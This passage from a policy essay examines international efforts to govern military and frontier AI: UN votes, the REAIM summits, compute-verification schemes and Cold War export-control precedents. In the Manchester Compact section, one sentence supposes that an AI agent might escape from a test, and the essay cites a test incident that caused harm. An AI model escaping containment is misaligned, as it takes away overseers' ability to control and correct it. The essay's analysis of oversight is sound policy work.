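4. At about 2 am on Saturday the text still promised to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that.
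5. By 3:30 am "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Nobody has settled what it will contain or whether it will be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

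Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both the United States and Russia. But the late-night objections in that account all came from Russia, and the Associated Press also reports that campaigners blamed the obstruction largely on Russia. The United States wanted a weak text too, but it may not have needed to block a strong one, because Russia was already doing so.

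### Votes in the General Assembly

No single country can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so its votes give a better idea of how much support rules have. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstained | How did the US vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
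| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) confirms the latest count. In October 2026, 163 countries supported the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The American switch from yes to no in 2025 matters far more than the loss of two votes, because totals can change slightly when delegations miss votes. In November 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved that year's resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Support rose to 166 a month later after Botswana, Grenada and three other countries recorded votes in favour, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

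The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States voted against it, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China and two NATO members, Poland and Türkiye, abstained.

On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Military AI includes software for planning, logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. The resolution only arranged informal discussions in Geneva, but the United States and Russia both voted against it.

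A third resolution demanded human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It passed with much weaker support, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it.

### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss military AI outside the UN's slower procedures. The hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, so REAIM is open to most rivals but not all. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" there, which asked governments to use military AI responsibly but gave few details.

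The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more specific document, the Blueprint for Action. It called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, among other things. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China declined.

At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's commitments, by Reuters' count. The United States joined China in refusing, while its allies Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea signed. The commitments now excluded the two countries with the best AI and applied mainly to countries that buy or borrow AI from them.

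The United States launched its own alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and published a revised version that November. Countries that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Much of this resembles NATO's principles, but the declaration is open to any country. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted it.

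By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, including all three AUKUS partners. Most were American allies or close partners, and neither China nor Russia was among them. The declaration has been a way to spread allied practice to friendly countries such as Singapore and Morocco, but it has done nothing to restrain rivals.

### Civilian AI and the gap between the forums

The UN has two newer bodies for AI, both limited to civilian uses. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel, which summarises research on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue, at which governments discuss policy. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

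In November 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and address support for the panel and the dialogue. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said countries supported it because they wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain states and corporations. The draft also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to a Russian state media report (Aleshin, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026).

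Some American allies voted against the draft, even though they might have found that argument appealing after the June order on Anthropic's models. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty devoted to AI. Its convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and to address the risks from private use. Countries outside Europe can also join. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

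The military forums deal with weapons and how armed forces use AI, while the civilian ones exclude military uses. Neither kind fully covers a frontier model, which can serve both purposes. For example, the Council of Europe's convention would apply if a welfare office used such a model to decide who gets benefits. But the convention would not limit the compute a developer could use to train the model, require tests of the model's ability to attack networks, or give Canada any right to keep using the model.

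The November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in England came closer to filling the gap than any other international meeting with both superpowers. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to work together on the risks but accepted no limits.

### Washington, Beijing and the Manchester Compact

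The United States and China can also deal with each other directly, without needing more than a hundred other countries to agree. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had refused to endorse the Blueprint, which contained much the same commitment, in Seoul two months earlier. It may have disliked other parts of the document, or preferred to make such a promise to an equal.

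Under President Trump, the best-documented dealings with China have concerned chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed a trade truce. In December Trump announced that he had told Xi he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the next month. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two governments would talk about AI safeguards aimed at keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. That is a sensible place to start because neither government wants terrorists to have such a model. But Bessent announced only an intention to talk, not an agreed limit, and the US government has since accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

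In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China presents it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. An organisation that offered training and open-weight models could appeal more than another set of principles to countries that Washington will not supply. The United States is unlikely to accept safety rules from a body that its main competitor set up and hosts.

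In the most recent proposal, on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham suggested that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

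The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so its membership suits an agreement about frontier AI better than NATO's or the G7's. It leaves out most of the world's countries, but very few of those develop frontier models. It decides by consensus, and its decisions are not legally binding. The promise to disclose incidents may have the best chance of being agreed, since a government can report that an AI agent escaped from a test without revealing how the model works.

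### Getting every country to agree

Any universal rule on AI is difficult to agree on, verify and enforce. The November conference illustrates the difficulty of reaching agreement. Under CCW practice, decisions need consensus, so one delegation can block a decision however much the majority concedes. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions allowing them to accept negotiations of any kind.

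Supporters of a treaty reply that they can move the talks to another forum. Talks on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) produced weak rules in 1996, and a group of countries then negotiated a complete ban elsewhere within about a year. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Løvold concludes that countries serious about regulating AI weapons must now look outside the CCW.

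A country that cannot block a treaty can still refuse to join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put Russia's neighbours in the same position.

Supporters answer that a treaty can influence countries outside it, for example by making banks and manufacturers reluctant to deal in the weapon. They also point to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which countries agreed in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. That precedent is encouraging but not very close, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers, while Russia and Ukraine both see autonomy as a way to keep drones working when the enemy jams their signals.

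Consensus is easier to imagine for frontier models than for drones, because fewer countries have to agree. Dozens of countries can make drones, but a limit on the largest training runs would work for now if the United States, China and the countries where their companies build data centres accepted it.

### Inspecting a data centre

The second difficulty is verifying that countries keep their promises, which is especially hard for autonomous weapons. A software update can let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets, and an inspector who examined the hardware would see no difference. Supporters of such rules reply that the laws of war have never depended on inspections. They want armed forces to record who approved each attack so that investigators can examine the records later.

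Frontier models are easier to check in one way, because training them takes a great many chips in very large buildings. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to declare every data centre with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and to notify each other before any training run of more than 10^27 operations. An inspection of a site with 100,000 H100s might work like this:

1. **Declaration.** The host government gives the site's location, owner and power supply, and the model and serial number of every chip.
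2. **Comparison with other evidence.** The inspectors compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and with satellite images. With servers and cooling, each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 140 megawatts. It would be hard to hide the substations and cooling equipment.
3. **Counting.** The inspectors visit and check a random sample of serial numbers. If the owner had secretly moved 1,000 of the 100,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the missing chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).
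4. **Calculating the maximum.** At 40% of the chips' rated speed on 16-bit numbers, the whole site would need about 293 days to reach 10^27 operations. At full speed it would need 117 days, and training on 8-bit numbers could halve both figures.
5. **Checking the work.** The inspectors now know that the site could break the rule within a few months. To find out whether it has, they need records of what the chips were doing.

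The last step is the hardest, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could do this on secure machines at the site, without taking the weights away.

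Monitoring existing chips would require at least new firmware, the basic software that controls them, and both the Chinese and American governments would have to trust it. China has little reason to install monitoring software from an American company, and the United States would be just as suspicious of software from Huawei.

| What could the inspectors learn? | What could they not learn? |
|---|---|
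| How many chips the site has, and of what type | Whether there are more chips at a site nobody declared |
| The most training it could have done since the last visit | What the finished model can do |
| Whether large numbers of chips have left | Whether someone has copied the weights to another country |
| With reliable records, whether a declared run stayed under the limit | Whether the owner later removed the model's safeguards, which takes little computing |

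Undeclared chips are a particular problem in China. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, sales records omit enough chips to fill at least two sites of the size in the example, and perhaps 16. The owner could also divide them among sites of 9,000 chips, each of which would need only about 13 megawatts and look much like an ordinary data centre. However, training one model across many sites is slower and harder.

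Better training methods gradually make the limit of 10^27 operations less effective. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, models that the limit was meant to cover will fall below it. The two governments could lower the limit, but they would then have more and smaller sites to inspect, and each change would need a new agreement.

Supporters reply that inspectors can miss some violations as long as they make a large one risky and slow enough for the other side to notice in time to respond. Satellites, spies and employees who report wrongdoing would add to what the inspectors found. Verification is also among the safer subjects for joint research, so the United States and China could develop verification methods together before agreeing on any limit.

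This reply is reasonable for very large training runs. It is much weaker for the hazards that most worried governments in 2026, such as an existing model finding flaws in software. Counting chips would not show whether an existing model is being used to attack a power grid.

Military secrecy is a further obstacle. A government that also ran defence software in a declared data centre would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. It could move that work to a separate building, but the other side would want to know what was in there.

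### Enforcing a rule

If inspectors found an illegal training run, the UN Security Council could impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The countries most able to break a rule on frontier AI could therefore block the punishment. General Assembly resolutions, the REAIM documents and the Political Declaration carry no penalties.

The usual reply is that countries often keep agreements because they want others to keep them. If China exceeded a limit on training, the United States could do the same, and China would lose whatever safety the limit had given it. That threat deters violations only if both governments value the limit. A country that believed it was about to gain a permanent lead would have less to fear from retaliation.

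Supporters can also argue that the countries that control the supply of chips could cut off a violator. Almost all the best chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. A violator would keep the chips it already had but would struggle to get new ones or spare parts. The threat is strongest against countries with small stockpiles, such as the Gulf states, and weaker against China, which already faces such restrictions and is building its own chip industry.

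It is hard to imagine anyone threatening to cut off supplies to the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply it, but both depend on American technology and military protection. China would see an agreement that only the United States could enforce as another form of export controls. Making companies responsible under their own countries' laws would partly address this, since an American developer would face an American court, but only if the American government were willing to prosecute.

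### How allies help or hinder the talks

American allies have often done the practical work of these negotiations without needing American permission. The Netherlands chaired the CCW expert group and, with South Korea, introduced the Assembly's resolutions on military AI. Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand, a member of Five Eyes, were among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November.

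The United States did not join them, however. In December 2025 it was the only NATO member to oppose the resolution on military AI, and none abstained. Neither of its AUKUS partners voted with it against the resolution on autonomous weapons. Close military cooperation evidently does not produce a common diplomatic position, even on weapons the partners are developing together.

Allies have been more united when they had the same interest or distrusted a resolution's sponsor. NATO's three nuclear powers all voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems, although they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, which covers communications as well as the decision to use the weapons. By voting against it, they missed a chance to side with most of the Assembly against Russia. The Western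 vote against the Russian draft in November 2026 was easier to justify on procedural grounds, but it let Russia pose as the defender of countries without their own AI.

Joint projects could make it harder to agree rules with states outside the alliance. The AUKUS partners plan to put payloads, potentially including weapons, on undersea vehicles that may lose contact with their operators. A treaty requiring constant human supervision would restrict those vehicles, so all three governments would have a reason to oppose it or seek an exemption. They would negotiate from a better position if they agreed now on which decisions a vehicle may never make on its own, and then proposed the same limit to all states.

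Allies could also test verification methods on one another. Britain and the United States could each declare one data centre, exchange inspectors, and see whether the inspectors could count the chips without learning the customers' secrets. A failure would do little harm between allies. If the method worked, they could propose it to China and offer the same access to an American site that they wanted to a Chinese one.

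The Manchester Compact gives Britain an early opportunity to try this approach with incident reports. Britain could agree a short reporting form with Canada, Australia and other willing governments. They could publish reports on their own failures, then ask the rest of the G20 to use the form. AISI's account of its August incident, in which its own test caused the harm, would be a credible first report.

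## What earlier nuclear and Cold War technology controls show

Long before AI, governments had to decide which technologies to share with allies and deny to rivals. The United States stopped sharing its nuclear weapons work with Britain in 1946 and resumed in 1958. Western countries ran a joint embargo against the Soviet bloc for more than four decades, and the main nuclear exporters formed a group that supports a treaty almost every country has joined. It is fairly clear how these arrangements turned out, but less clear why.

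### Britain's exclusion from the American bomb

Britain began a serious atomic bomb project in 1941 and merged it with the American-led Manhattan Project in 1943. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. Congress ended that collaboration by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, and stopped officials from sharing it with any foreign country. Few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreements. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if they had.

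Britain tested its own bomb off Western Australia in October 1952, but the Act did not cause the British programme. Ministers under Clement Attlee approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the Act. They wanted a deterrent against the Soviet Union and a place among the great powers, and they feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe as it had after the First World War. They formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and by then Britain's exclusion from American nuclear work had strengthened the case for one.

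Exclusion probably didn't speed up the engineering either. British scientists had helped to design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, so they knew that it worked and roughly how. But the Americans had kept them away from most of the work on producing plutonium, so the British had to repeat much of it at home. With full access they would almost certainly have finished sooner.

The Act mainly removed the alternatives to an independent British programme. In 1949 the American and British governments discussed having the United States make most of the weapons and allocate some to Britain. The talks collapsed in early 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos who had spied for the Soviet Union. If the United States had offered such a deal in 1946, Britain might have settled for a smaller programme, although few ministers wanted to do without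 one.

The Act also came too late to keep the design of the plutonium bomb secret. Fuchs had passed it to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the Soviets tested a copy in 1949, three years before the British test.

Cooperation returned in stages. From the late 1950s, the Royal Air Force could carry American nuclear bombs under Project E, but American personnel kept custody of them on British bases. Britain needed American consent to use the bombs and could not easily spread them among more airfields. It replaced them in its main bomber force as soon as it had enough British bombs.

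Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" themselves, a condition that only Britain met. The United States and Britain then signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain later conducted 24 nuclear tests at the American test site in Nevada.

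This history supports the British view that an ally with something of its own to offer gets better terms. With AI, though, an ally would have to keep building newer models, whereas a bomb from 1952 still worked as a deterrent after the Americans had better ones. An AI model that is a year out of date may miss the software flaws that an attacker's newer model finds.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

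The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949, coordinated the West's embargo on strategic technology for the Soviet bloc. By the end, its 17 members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. It met in Paris and operated without a treaty.

CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with possible military uses. The industrial list caused the most arguments because it included computers and machine tools that civilian factories also wanted. If a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, it applied to the Dutch government. If the government supported the sale, it asked the committee for an exception, and any other member could block the sale by objecting. Members could approve some less sensitive items without asking the committee.

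The veto's effectiveness depended on each member's enforcement, because CoCom had no inspectors or courts and relied on national customs officers to catch illegal sales and national prosecutors to punish them. The United States also pressured its allies, for example through a 1951 law that threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, Britain decided in 1957 to stop applying the extra restrictions that CoCom members had placed on trade with China, and others followed.

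The best-known violation involved companies from two close US allies. Between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine delivered four large milling machines, with electronic controls from Norway's Kongsberg, to a Leningrad shipyard. The machines could cut the complicated curves of quiet submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had obtained its export licence by describing them as a much simpler model. Hitori Kumagai, who worked for the trading company that arranged the sale, reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

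After the sale became public in 1987, Japan prosecuted two executives and strengthened its export laws. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Some American politicians blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter. The machines probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. The submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, and Soviet designers had also learned from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, how easily the Americans could track them.

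In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies supported the CoCom embargo but wanted shorter lists of controlled goods and better cooperation with allies. It estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno found that allies cooperated best when the controls concentrated on goods of clear military value and the United States followed the rules itself. Cooperation weakened when the United States requested many exceptions for its own companies or tried to use the embargo to damage the Soviet economy.

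The embargo's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Soviet Union's own failings. Soviet-bloc engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, which went on sale in the mid-1960s, but their first versions appeared only in the early 1970s. The embargo made it harder to buy or study the originals, but central planning and poor manufacturing would have caused delays anyway.

CoCom is a fairly close precedent for controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, since these are physical goods from a few allied countries. Mastanduno's finding suggests that Washington would have more trouble keeping Dutch and Japanese support if it sold American chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales there. The Toshiba case also shows that someone has to inspect shipments of listed items. CoCom is a poor guide to controlling AI models, because its members tried to stop sales to the other bloc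 and seldom had reason to cut one another off.

### Nuclear and missile suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime each began with seven governments and later added members. The table compares them with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is open to all states, and with the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor.

| Arrangement | Members at the start | Members now | Legally binding? | Main subject |
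|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | More than 40 in 1970 | About 190 | Yes | Nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear energy |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 in 1975 | 48 | No | Nuclear exports, including dual-use equipment |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 in 1987 | 35 | No | Missiles, large drones and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 in 1996 | 42 | No | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods |

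India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted the first of these clubs, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to the suppliers' own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the test showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders, alongside the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan, so the NSG was never a Western bloc. The founders' main common interest was selling nuclear technology without helping their customers build bombs. China joined in 2004.

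The treaty and the suppliers divided the work as follows:

- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty** contains the basic bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to such countries only if the material is under inspection.
- **The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** carries out the inspections.
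- **The Zangger Committee** decides which equipment counts as specialised, because the treaty has no list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) puts its membership at 39.
- **The NSG** adds further conditions and covers technology and dual-use goods as well. A rotor for a uranium centrifuge is specialised equipment, while a machine tool that could make the rotor is a dual-use item.
- **Each government** decides on its own export licences. The NSG does not vote on sales, but a member that refuses to sell a dual-use item tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing.

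The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also made the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) stronger and easier to defend. The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, while Iraq, a treaty member, bought dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme. In 1990 a committee at the treaty's review conference recommended that suppliers sell only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. The NSG, a group of a few dozen exporters, adopted that condition in 1992, and the treaty's members, including most of those exporters' customers, endorsed it in 1995.

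Excluded states still objected that suppliers were writing rules for everyone else in private. The IAEA document acknowledges a concern that the NSG wanted to deprive other countries of nuclear technology. It says that suppliers have refused few treaty members and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. This is plausible, but the document gives no figures, and countries that expect a refusal may not apply.

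The NSG's treatment of India strengthened the objection. India never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, but in 2008 the suppliers agreed to sell it nuclear technology for inspected civilian sites. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons partly for the same access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the decision left the NSG's purpose unclear.

India and Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016. Their applications were still pending when the nuclear policy analyst Hibbs (2024) reviewed them in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, notes that the United States, Russia, France and Britain support India, but that members decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

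Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the export rules deserve some of the credit, and so do military alliances. The American alliance with South Korea, for example, helped to enforce the treaty in the mid-1970s. The United States pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, to abandon a secret weapons programme and a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and dropped the plant soon afterwards.

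The missile regime has no comparable treaty. A country that gives up missiles gets no legal right to anything in return, and no international agency inspects missile factories. Members helped stop Condor II, a missile project involving Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, but they could not prevent North Korea from selling missiles to Iran and Pakistan. China applied to join in 2004 and did not get in, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

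An AI suppliers' club would currently look more like the Missile Technology Control Regime than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), because no treaty restricts what countries may do with a frontier model. Its members could still borrow the NSG's most useful idea and make inspection a condition of sale, so that anyone buying a large number of chips would have to let inspectors visit its data centre. The suppliers would have to create an inspectorate first, and the arrangement would work much better if China joined as a supplier, as the Soviet Union joined the NSG in 1975.

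### Russia inside the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom dissolved in March 1994, and its members wanted a successor that Russia could join. They agreed to keep their existing restrictions until it was ready, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The successor, called the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia and Ukraine among its founders. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, apply them through their own laws and report some of their sales and refusals.

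Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports, as CoCom members could. ASML's most advanced machines were on the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch government could still decide for itself whether to let China buy one, so US officials had to lobby it. But any member can block changes to the lists, because these require consensus.

That became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many of the proposed additions would have made it harder for Russia to buy advanced technology, and Russia could veto them. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress as "effectively stalled", which slightly overstates the problem, since members still made small updates in 2024 and 2025. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, cites an analysis that found no easy way to expel Russia, which would not vote for its own removal and values its veto. Montenegro's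 government also accuses Russia of obstructing new members, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers, chipmaking and aerospace technology that matched those of several partners. It also created an exception for exports to countries with similar rules, which gave allies a commercial reason to copy the American controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes the first countries to qualify as close Western European allies, Australia and Japan.

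The European Commission could legally add items to the common EU list only to reflect international commitments, and Wassenaar had never adopted the extra controls. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted these controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Commission treated this as a sufficient commitment. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) notes that people often call the situation "Wassenaar minus one".

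The new EU list took effect in November 2025, and Britain adopted similar entries a month later. The EU used the same method in 2026 for a wider range of goods. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips and equipment for making the masks used in chip production. They came into force on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

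These controls have gaps. The EU's common rules came 14 months after the American ones, although some allies had acted earlier, and Wassenaar members such as India and Türkiye need not adopt them. But the countries that acted outside the arrangement, where Russia could not block them, still used technical descriptions that experts had discussed inside it. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, finds that states made no significant effort to dismantle the existing agreements in 2025, which suggests that many still value them.

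China's foreign ministry accuses certain countries of turning the export control groups into "a new COCOM", but The Star reports that China has used Wassenaar's lists in its own regulations, including for some drones. A rival that rejects an arrangement as hostile may still copy its technical work if that work is public and useful. Allies could work out a definition of a dangerous AI capability or a format for incident reports in an open forum, and adopt it themselves if one country blocked it. This would work less well for a limit on AI training, which would have little value unless China and the United States both observed it.

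### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each of Toshiba's milling machines was several metres tall, and a buyer could not quickly make another from it. But a thief can copy a model's weights as quickly as any other large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

Encryption software is a closer precedent. The United States classed strong encryption as a military item, but Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and scanned it back into computers overseas. The US government relaxed most of the rules in 2000. Governments would have similar trouble recalling an open-weight model. Wassenaar members can remove software from their lists once it enters the public domain. Unlike PGP,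 a frontier model needs expensive chips to serve many users, so hardware controls would still limit what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Private companies also hold far more of today's AI technology than they did of nuclear technology in 1946. The US government then owned the bomb factories and the material they produced, so Congress could end cooperation with Britain by passing one law. Frontier models belong to companies, which had chosen their own foreign partners before the US government intervened in June 2026. An ally that wants access now has to persuade both the developer and the government. CoCom also had to control private companies, and the Toshiba case shows that a company may mislead its own government to make a sale. But officials can watch the few frontier developers more easily than they could watch every maker of machine tools.

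Hosted access has no exact Cold War equivalent, although Project E came close. In 1946 Congress stopped American scientists from telling Britain anything new, but the British still knew what they had learned at Los Alamos. The June 2026 order took away a working tool within hours and left its users with little they could build on. Washington can also restore hosted access quickly. It lifted that order after 18 days, whereas Britain waited 12 years to regain access to American nuclear information. An ally that expects interruptions of a few weeks needs a good substitute, but one that expects to lose access for years has much the same reason to build its own system as Attlee's ministers had to build a bomb.

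## Whether a bloc makes an AI race safer or more dangerous

When the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, it gave Britain, an ally, a stronger reason to build its own bomb. China has even more reason to build the AI it cannot buy. A bloc-based arrangement shares technology among allies or chosen partners and may deny it to others. Its supporters generally expect China to try to build its own AI, but they believe the members can stay ahead, and some add that a comfortable lead would give them time to make AI safe. Critics fear that trying to get ahead would make both sides careless or provoke an attack.

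### A coalition of democracies

The best-known case for a bloc is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary lead could give it military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition in return for the benefits.

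Amodei's argument for the entente was mainly about power. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance, so he wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the safety argument more clearly. He thought safety would be far easier to manage with a two-year lead than with a two-month one. A developer two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still finish first, while one two months ahead would lose first place if it spent three months on extra tests.

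That argument works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The 2024 entente was supposed to scale up quickly, which would use the lead to build even more capable models instead.

It is also uncertain how much allies could add to the lead. American companies have built nearly all the frontier models, so the allies have little frontier research to pool. Their main contribution is control over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, which can slow China down. US chip controls date from 2022, but the lead was still only about eight months in April 2026. China might have caught up completely without the controls, but the controls have not produced a lead close to two years.

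### Access in return for safety rules

A second proposal from 2024, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), makes safety the condition of membership. Its model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which set out America's hopes for peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and using tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

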